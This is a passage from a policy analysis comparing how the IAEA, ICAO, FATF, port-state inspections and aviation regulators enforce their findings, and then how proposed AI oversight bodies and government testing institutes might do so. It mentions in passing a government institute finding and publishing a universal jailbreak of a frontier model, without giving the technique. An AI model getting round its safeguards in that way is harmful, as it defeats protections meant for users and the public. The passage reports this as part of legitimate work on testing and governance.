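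Unlike all of these offices, the Danish Board of Technology consulted the public. For a consensus conference, it recruited about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of a technology and gave them background material over two weekends. They then questioned experts in public and wrote a report with recommendations. This method addressed a criticism that some scholars made of OTA, that experts' choices about what to study and how to compare harms involve values. But 15 people cannot represent a country, and politicians could easily ignore their recommendations.

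In late 2011 a new Danish government decided to end the Danish Board of Technology's grant of €1 million to €2 million a year. The Board became a private foundation in 2012 and has since been funded mainly by projects for the EU and other clients. It kept its methods and much of its expertise, but it now has to study topics that clients will pay for. Ending the grant saved the Danish state very little, as closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had for the US Congress, so a small budget does little to protect such an office from losing its funding.

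### What an assessor needs

A certifier can charge the companies that need its certificates, but an office that assesses technology has no applicants to charge. It could ask AI companies to pay for a study of AI's effects on employment, but readers would have good reason to doubt the result. Public money is therefore the obvious source, and the office has to persuade politicians to renew it without the leverage of a certificate it could withhold.

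An assessor needs closer contact with politicians than a certifier should have with its clients, because legislators will not use reports that ignore what they want to know. A certificate loses its value if the manufacturer chooses which tests to run. The experience of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) suggests that legislators should choose the questions but have no say in hiring or in the text of the reports. It also suggests serving ordinary members as well as committee chairs, since ordinary members vote on the budget too.

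An assessor can publish a disagreement and explain what would settle it, while a certifier has to reach a verdict. This freedom is useful when the evidence is weak, as it often is with a new technology. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which also assesses without certifying, has to explain disagreements to governments that have much less in common than the two American political parties.

Access to evidence may be the hardest problem for an assessor of AI. OTA could subpoena witnesses but apparently never did, because companies were usually glad to help. But GAO noted in its 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment that developers did not disclose some key technical information. A certifier could refuse the certificate until the company supplied the data, whereas GAO could only report that the information was missing and leave Congress to decide whether to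 require it.

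## How findings are enforced

GAO can only report a problem and leave Congress to act, and bodies backed by treaties and inspectors are often similarly limited. The IAEA cannot fine Iran, and ICAO cannot ground an airline. Governments, banks or port inspectors decide whether a bad finding has consequences.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the IAEA's reporting procedure as automatic in theory, because under the Statute each step "shall" follow. In practice, the Board has to decide what counts as non-compliance, and the term still has no accepted definition (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*).

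Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. It does not have to prove that the state diverted material, let alone built a weapon. If proof were required, a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors out.

By 2022 the agency had reported six states, according to Carlson. The Security Council's responses varied widely.

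| State | Year of finding | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Had already imposed sanctions and ordered disarmament after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing, since a new government had disclosed its predecessor's breach |
| North Korea | 1993 | Asked it to comply, and imposed sanctions only in 2006, after missile and nuclear tests |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programmes |
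| Iran | 2006 | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |

Only Iran's referral led fairly directly to new sanctions. Romania and Libya had already confessed, so there was nothing left to enforce.

The IAEA has a few penalties of its own besides the loss of voting rights for members that owe it money. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material and equipment that the agency or its members have supplied. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. A state that has built its own enrichment plants has little to lose from such penalties. In 2007 the Board stopped 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects in Iran, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

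### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The finding mainly concerned old activities. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had not credibly explained them. The agency concluded that three of these sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

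The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council at that point. The IAEA's resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) deferred the decision on when to report and expressed support for talks between Iran and the United States. The Board probably hoped that the threat of a referral would help the talks.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote. Within a week, Director General Rafael Grossi said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. But the agency had no say in how governments used its finding, and it lost access to the places it most needed to inspect because of the strikes.

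The IAEA reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. That month the Board passed another resolution, demanding information about the enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped all field verification because of the fighting. Verification resumed about three months later with one inspection, at the Bushehr power plant.

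In June 2026 the Board again did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, the Board regretted a year without verification but said only that it stood ready to take further action. It referred Iran on 9 September, almost 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia, China and Niger voted against.

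The referral imposes no sanctions by itself, as IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) explains. New sanctions need at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which include Russia and China. Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to renew the panel of experts that monitors existing sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the proposal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. A 2022 rule then required the General Assembly to debate the veto, but the Assembly could not override it. In the debate, China blamed the dispute on the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on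 Iran* (2026).

The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the veto. Any participant in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously breaking it, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and six earlier resolutions came back into force that September. Russia and China regard the move as invalid, and the snapback cannot make them apply the sanctions. Without the panel of experts, it is also harder to document who is ignoring them.

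In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, but had not seen Iran's since June 2025. The agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the first strikes began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to access.

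Iran has an interest in blaming the attacks for its lack of cooperation, and it had withheld explanations about its undeclared sites for years before them. But a government that expects more bombing has a reason not to say where its uranium is. One of the states pressing hardest for access to the bombed sites took part in bombing them, which makes the agency's job harder even though the agency had no part in that decision.

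### What ICAO's auditors score

Aviation relies less on collective punishment. ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999 and publishes a score for each state. Other governments can use these scores when deciding which countries' airlines to admit.

Auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, each based on the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standards or its guidance. A state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the average score of 159 states in each of the eight audit areas.

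| Area | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and regulations | 67.3% | 78.8% |
| Organisation of the aviation authority | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| Personnel licensing and training | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| Aircraft operations | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Airworthiness | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| Accident investigation | 53.5% | 56.1% |
| Air navigation services | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Airports and ground aids | 60.1% | 66.4% |

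The overall average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7%, but states improved their rules and staffing more than their oversight. ICAO groups its questions by the task a state has to carry out. Scores for laws, regulations, organisation, staff qualifications and technical guidance rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while scores for licensing, surveillance and fixing known safety problems rose by only 3.7. In North and Central America and the Caribbean, the score for fixing known problems fell from 64% to 57%.

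The main score also counts every question equally, so an outdated manual can lower a state's score as much as a shortage of inspectors. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

When auditors find a deficiency that puts flights at immediate risk, ICAO declares a significant safety concern. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that the concern is about the state's oversight and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. In 2025 ICAO carried out 15 safety audits and declared one new concern, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025). At that rate, auditing all 193 members would take about 13 years. ICAO chooses which states to visit partly by risk and checks some corrections between audits, but a score can still be many years old. Ten visits or other activities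 were also postponed at states' request between 2022 and 2024.

It is hard to say how many lives the audits have saved. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. Accidents have fallen well below that projection, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the audits from those of better aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training. ICAO itself gives technology and other safety measures part of the credit.

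### American ratings and the European ban

The FAA began assessing foreign aviation authorities in the early 1990s, before ICAO's audits were compulsory. It rates countries rather than airlines, putting a country in Category 1 if its authority oversees airlines in line with ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it does not, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. The assessments cover countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flights with U.S. airlines.

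In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, and U.S. airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights, although Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021).

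The Mexican airline association had predicted serious damage to both countries' industries. Mexico Business News' *Air Safety Rating Downgrade Less Damaging Than Expected* reported that airlines were carrying on much as before. But that report came early, and a ban on growth does most of its harm later, as rivals add the flights that the banned airlines wanted. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023, after almost 28 months. India had taken only a little over 14 months in 2014 and 2015, partly because it had already started to hire more inspectors. Thailand, which the FAA downgraded in December 2015, took more than nine years.

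One body's finding can also lead regulators in other countries to act, as happened with Thailand. ICAO audited the country in early 2015 and publicly declared a significant safety concern that June, mainly because its aviation department had certified airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights before the FAA acted. The Thai government replaced the department with a new authority and reassessed its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

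The European Union can go further and ban airlines from its airspace. Since 2006 the European Commission has published a list of banned airlines. EASA and experts from the member states advise it, using ICAO's audits and spot checks on foreign aircraft at European airports. In June 2025 the list covered 169 airlines, 142 of them because of poor oversight in 17 states.

The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in July 2007, after two crashes that year had killed more than 120 people. It cleared Garuda, the national airline, and three others two years later, and the rest in June 2018. Indonesia's ICAO score rose from about 45% in 2014 to 80% in 2017. The ban was not the only reason for the government to reform, since the American downgrade of 2007 and Indonesia's growing air traffic also gave it reasons to do so. But clearing Garuda first was sensible. An airline that operates carefully under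 a weak authority can escape the European ban, whereas under the American system it has to wait for its government to improve.

A Category 2 rating also protects American airlines from foreign competition, at least for a time. This gives the United States a reason to keep enforcing the system, but it also makes the country look self-interested when it downgrades others. ICAO's standards help counter that impression because the FAA has to judge other countries by rules those countries have agreed to.

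### Whether aviation can reach a powerful state

The FAA also downgraded Russia's air safety rating in April 2022, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. The downgrade came after Russia had put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without the approval of the countries where they were already registered. ICAO declared a significant safety concern that June. But the United States and the EU had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war in Ukraine, so the downgrade had little additional effect. Russian airlines kept flying within Russia and to countries that accepted them.

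ICAO also audits the United States. The Air Current reported that one audit of the FAA found no significant safety concerns, while the agency was under criticism for its oversight of Boeing. Even if ICAO had found one, few governments would have wanted to shut out American airlines.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA, the American regulator, at first defended the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March. Each government used its power over its own airspace, so no international body had to vote. China and the EU were markets too important for Boeing to lose, so their bans had much more effect than a small country's would have.

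### The financial grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on banks and investors to act on its findings because it is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. The G7 countries set it up in Paris in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later expanded its work to include terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as how banks identify customers and how governments trace the owners of companies.

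Experts from other governments review each country's laws and test how well they work in practice. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can put it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list, and agree a plan for reform with its government. They update the list three times a year. The FATF also keeps a much shorter black list, which has included North Korea and Iran, and asks governments to take active measures against the countries on it.

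A bank that moves money for criminals risks large fines, so it may ask customers from countries on the FATF's grey list for more documents, charge them more or close their accounts, even though the FATF does not tell banks to stop dealing with those countries. The EU often adds grey-listed countries to its own list, which obliges European banks to make extra checks.

The best-known estimate of the damage from grey-listing comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They compared 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, using a statistical method that selects control variables from a large set. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. In separate estimates for each type of capital, direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%,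 and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%.

That average is probably too high for many countries. Governments that neglect money laundering may also neglect other things that worry investors, and statistical controls can't capture all of them. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024, yet UN figures show direct investment there rising from about $21 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2023. Before South Africa was listed in 2023, the consultancy Intellidex expected the listing to cost the economy less than 1% of GDP if the government reformed quickly, and up to 3% if it did not. Intellidex was forecasting output, which usually falls by less than capital inflows do, so its figures are not directly comparable with the average.

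Payment records also suggest a smaller effect. In 2016 Matthew Collin and two colleagues examined transfers through SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. They found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

There is better evidence that the list changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries, especially if they depended on international markets. By 2024 the FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries and removed over 80 of them after reforms. But passing a law is easier than convicting launderers, and a government under pressure may copy a foreign statute that its courts then rarely use.

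Grey-listing hurts weaker states most. In February 2025, 14 of the 25 countries on the grey list were African. A bank may consider extra checks worthwhile for a rich client in Dubai but not for a small charity or a family receiving money from abroad in Mali. Poor countries also have fewer officials to carry out reforms. The FATF accepted part of this criticism in October 2024. When choosing which countries to review for listing, it now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with large financial sectors. The poorest countries can get up to two years to improve, and the FATF expects to list about half as many low-capacity countries in its next round of reviews.

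Some rich countries have been listed. Iceland spent a year on the grey list from 2019, and Malta a year from 2021. The largest states, however, have avoided listing. The FATF did not list the United States in 2016, although reviewers gave it the lowest grade for its rules on finding out who really owns a company. The members suspended Russia in 2023 but have not put it on the grey or black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The FATF decides by consensus, so a country with enough allies among the members can block a listing, much as Russia and China block sanctions on Iran.

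### Inspecting ships in port

Port authorities can inspect a foreign ship without asking the government that registered it. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's coasts.

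An inspector boards a ship, examines its certificates and looks for visible faults. If the faults are serious, the inspector detains the ship until its owner repairs it. The Paris group carries out about 17,000 inspections a year and has recently detained around 4% of the ships. The inspectors also apply the main safety conventions to ships from countries that have not ratified them, so a registry gains no advantage by staying out of a treaty.

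The group publishes the results for each flag, meaning the state where a ship is registered. Its long-standing method starts from a standard of 7% detentions over three years and allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and those in between are grey. With 300 inspections, the limits are 13.2 and 28.8, so a flag with 13 or fewer detentions is white and one with 29 or more is black. With 3,000 inspections, the limits are 186.5 and 233.5. As a share of inspections, the grey band runs from 4.4% to 9.6% for the smaller flag but only from 6.2% to 7.8% for the larger one. The method avoids blacklisting a small flag for a few unlucky inspections, but a flag with fewer than about 50 inspections cannot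 reach the white list even with no detentions.

The lists affect how often ships are delayed. Inspectors board high-risk ships about every six months, while low-risk ships can go two or three years between inspections. Shipowners therefore have a commercial reason to choose a well-regarded flag. Under EU rules, a ship under a black-listed flag can be banned from ports in the region after its third detention in three years. The first ban lasts at least three months, and repeated offences can lead to a permanent one.

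The Paris group also ranks classification societies by the share of detentions for which inspectors hold them responsible. If a society passes a ship with a rusted hull, the mistake can count against it in this public ranking. This partly makes up for shipowners choosing and paying the society. The inspector gets no fee for passing the ship, and neither the owner nor the society has a say in who inspects it.

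In a 2008 study of Swedish port inspections, Pierre Cariou and two colleagues found that the number of faults on a ship fell by an average of 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because a ship with unusually many faults at one inspection is likely to have fewer at the next. Visible faults are also easier to fix than poor maintenance or tired crews. Still, these inspections achieve more than most audits, because the owner has to pay for the repairs before the ship can leave.

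Port inspection works well only on ships that need to trade at strict ports, because other ships can go elsewhere. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil rarely call in Europe or North America, and some sail under false flags. These tankers can spill oil off a coast where no inspector has ever boarded them.

### Comparing the four

| | Who has to act | Who bears the cost | How fast it acts | Can it reach a powerful state? |
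|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA referral | The Board, then the Security Council | States that give up trade, and the population under sanctions | Almost 15 months from finding to referral for Iran in 2025–26 | Not if a permanent member objects |
| Aviation ratings and bans | One government, or the EU | Airlines from the listed state, and their partners and passengers | Immediately for new routes, but assessments take months | Sometimes, if it needs a large foreign market |
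| Grey list | FATF members, then banks | Banks, their customers and the listed economy | Usually after a year's warning | Rarely, since members decide by consensus |
| Port inspection | One port authority | The port state, and the owner of a detained ship | The same day | Its merchant ships, if they visit |

The speed of enforcement depends mostly on how many governments have to agree. A harbour inspector can detain a ship in an afternoon, while the IAEA's Board spent more than a year deciding when to use a power it already had against Iran. The Board had reason to wait, because sanctions on a country do far more harm than detaining a ship, and negotiations might have made them unnecessary. But Iran could also use the delay to its advantage.

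Governments are more willing to enforce findings when they lose little by doing so. A country that stops buying Iranian oil has to find another supplier, and may see a rival buy the oil at a discount. The United States, by contrast, loses almost nothing when it issues a Category 2 rating. Port inspections are more expensive for the authorities that carry them out, but they also protect those authorities' coasts. Proposals to ban imports of AI from uncertified states would depend on importing countries having a similar self-interest.

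Enforcement through a market also works without unanimous support. Russia can veto a sanctions resolution, but it cannot make the port of Rotterdam accept an unsafe ship. But market enforcement lets those who control the largest markets choose which findings to act on. The United States and the EU can shut out a negligent country's airlines, while that country can do little in return if US or EU oversight fails.

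## Existing and proposed bodies for AI

Governments could enforce AI standards much as the EU enforces aviation standards, by barring products from countries with weak oversight. The best-known plan for this dates from 2023, and no government has adopted it. For now, government institutes and private evaluators do most of the outside testing of AI models, and they usually need the companies' permission.

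### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify each state's regulation instead of each company or model, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Governments would regulate their own AI companies, and the organisation would check whether each government's oversight met an international minimum, as ICAO does in aviation.

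If a country failed certification, other states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and could also stop selling it specialised AI chips. Governments often leave enforcement to others because it reduces their trade, so the proposal would make enforcement a condition of certification. If country A lost its certificate, country B would have to ban A's products or lose its own certificate, and with it access to other members' markets. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rule, whereas they normally have to act together to enforce one.

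This is clever, but it would work badly against a country the others cannot do without. If the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to give up American AI or face a ban too, and many would probably leave the organisation. The ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes, and far more products involve AI now than in 2023.

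The organisation would need access mainly to regulators, since domestic officials would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage, because states with leading AI companies worry that foreign inspectors would steal their technology. The organisation could monitor companies directly for states that have no inspectors of their own. Its board would include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

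The proposal's summary and recommendations do not specify a source of funding. They include cheap membership for developing states, so richer states would presumably pay more. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, whose products the scheme would cover.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies used the most powerful models. That would give it more authority over private companies than the IAEA has over nuclear plants, which national regulators license.

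Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal is closer to jurisdictional certification. An International AI Agency would monitor domestic regulation, and a separate agreement on chips would enforce its findings by barring states without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips.

Chips are a better target for a ban than finished goods. Few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide, so inspectors could count the chips, as they do with uranium. But the United States and a few allies control most of the supply, which would let them decide how strictly to enforce the agency's findings. China makes its own AI chips and could get by without a certificate, though it would be worse off. A chip ban also wouldn't stop anyone who had a copy of a dangerous model and enough computers from running it.

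An AI agency that used the IAEA's funding formula would depend on the United States and China for nearly half its income, and their companies build most frontier AI and would have the most to lose from its findings. The IAEA has a milder form of this problem, because the countries in its hardest recent cases, such as Iran and Syria, paid little of its budget.

### Who signed the September statement

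On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They said that outside experts should have enough access to assess the risks and that governments should share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed capability thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). None of these requests covers who would pay.

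The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, so her signature did not commit France.

The six absent countries pay about 58% of the UN's regular budget, so a body set up by the signatories alone would lack the usual largest funders. It would still be possible, since a testing body could cost far less than the UN. Access to AI systems would be a bigger problem than funding, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. The EU could still demand access in return for entry to its market, and some other signatories could copy its law.

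Stanciuc reports that, despite Britain's absence, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

### The UN panel and the November vote

The UN has a scientific panel that assesses AI but does not certify anything. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a yearly dialogue between governments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality.

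The UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 over American objections, and Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The panel has no right to see a company's models or data. Its reports are meant to inform policy without recommending any, much like those of the US Office of Technology Assessment, and no one is required to act if a report raises concerns. The founding resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources. Governments therefore don't have to provide new funding, but the panel has to compete for staff within an organisation that is short of money.

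In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) takes these figures from the UN press release of 25 November, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which excludes military AI and goes to the full Assembly in December.

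Only 43% of the states that took part voted in favour, whereas the Assembly had created the panel without a vote. But many opponents objected more to the draft than to a role for the UN. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural.

Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue. A small country that cannot afford to travel to the meetings has little influence over AI rules, even if it has a vote.

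The Arms Control Association reported that the United States, when it voted against an earlier resolution on military AI, warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". A US government that holds this view is unlikely to pay dues to an international certifier.

### China's organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It launched a year later with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). China had presented it mainly as a way to share technology with developing countries and coordinate rules, neither of which requires inspectors or penalties.

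The organisation's independence will depend partly on how members divide the cost. China's share of the UN budget is about 20%. If the other 28 signatories' shares totalled 5%, a scale based on the UN's would have China pay four-fifths of the dues. China could pay an even larger share if funding were voluntary. In either case the organisation would find it hard to criticise a Chinese company, just as a body that relied on American money would find it hard to criticise an American one.

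### Three government testers

Britain, the United States and the EU have public offices that examine frontier models. The table lists the most recent firm budget figure for each office, and the figures come from different years.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | British taxpayers, about £66m a year in 2025 | US taxpayers, up to $10m in fiscal 2024 | The EU budget, about €46.5m at the start |
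| Who governs | Ministers, through the science department | The Commerce Secretary | The European Commission |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | A legal right |
| After a bad finding | Publication, or advice to ministers | Advice to the government | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw a model |

The British institute had roughly eight times as much money as the American one. It also publishes unwelcome results. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that OpenAI gave the institute GPT-5.5 before release, and that the institute found and published a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any subject. A private auditor might have worried about losing OpenAI as a client. The institute did not need OpenAI's money, but it did need OpenAI's permission to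 test the next model.

The British and American governments can redirect their AI institutes without passing a law. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An office that has to defend American companies abroad will find it harder to persuade other governments that its tests are neutral.

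The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model, either itself or through outside experts. Since August 2026 it has been able to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, about 19 times the Office's starting budget. The fines go to the general EU budget, so the Office gains no money from finding violations.

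But the Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants more AI investment in Europe. A commissioner could delay a case for trade or investment reasons unrelated to the model. A separate agency with its own director, like the European Medicines Agency, would be less exposed to these pressures, though the Commission would probably still make the final decision.

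### State laws on private verifiers

American states are trying to create a market for private checking of AI systems. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on the register from doing the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

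Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such an audit could show that a company followed its procedures without showing whether its model is safe. De Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the laws don't yet require an audit of any model.

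Unlike California, Illinois requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The requirement is part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). If developers hire their own auditors, as companies usually do under such laws, Illinois will have the conditions that made auditors lenient in Gujarat. California could limit the damage by removing bad auditors from its register, but only if somebody checks their work.

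Connecticut has chosen a pilot. A pilot is most useful if it includes a comparison, such as having a second team repeat some of the verifiers' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Without a comparison, it may show only that companies and verifiers can complete the paperwork.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the Californian laws because national and international standards are still developing and a separate state system could add to the confusion. This is a fair concern for a company that sells in fifty states. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do.

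State AI laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. Federal replacements have made little progress. Gadinis lists three competing ideas from September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause AI development until a new cabinet department was in place, Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wanted an industry regulator that reported to one of its officials. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order for a body with federal oversight then stalled because it lacked support within the administration.

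### How FINRA polices brokers

The Treasury's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules for about 3,200 firms, which it examines and can fine or expel. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join.

The firms that FINRA regulates fund it through yearly charges based on their income, staff and branches, and through fees on trades. FINRA has no rivals, so firms cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. It collects fines but does not use them for salaries, which gives its staff less reason to fine firms to raise money.

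The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most of its new rules. Brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then go to court. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator that could shut a company out of the market might face the same objection.

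FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board found that it had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA and its predecessor had also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his much larger fraud. Madoff ran that fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's remit, but the SEC, which had the power to investigate it, missed it too.

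### The companies' own authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The process would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once it had been shown to work. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Hassabis's framework did not specify how the body would be financed or whether it would have guaranteed access to models.

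OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an AI standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies decided to go ahead without government oversight after the White House draft stalled, and by late September they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce the standards.

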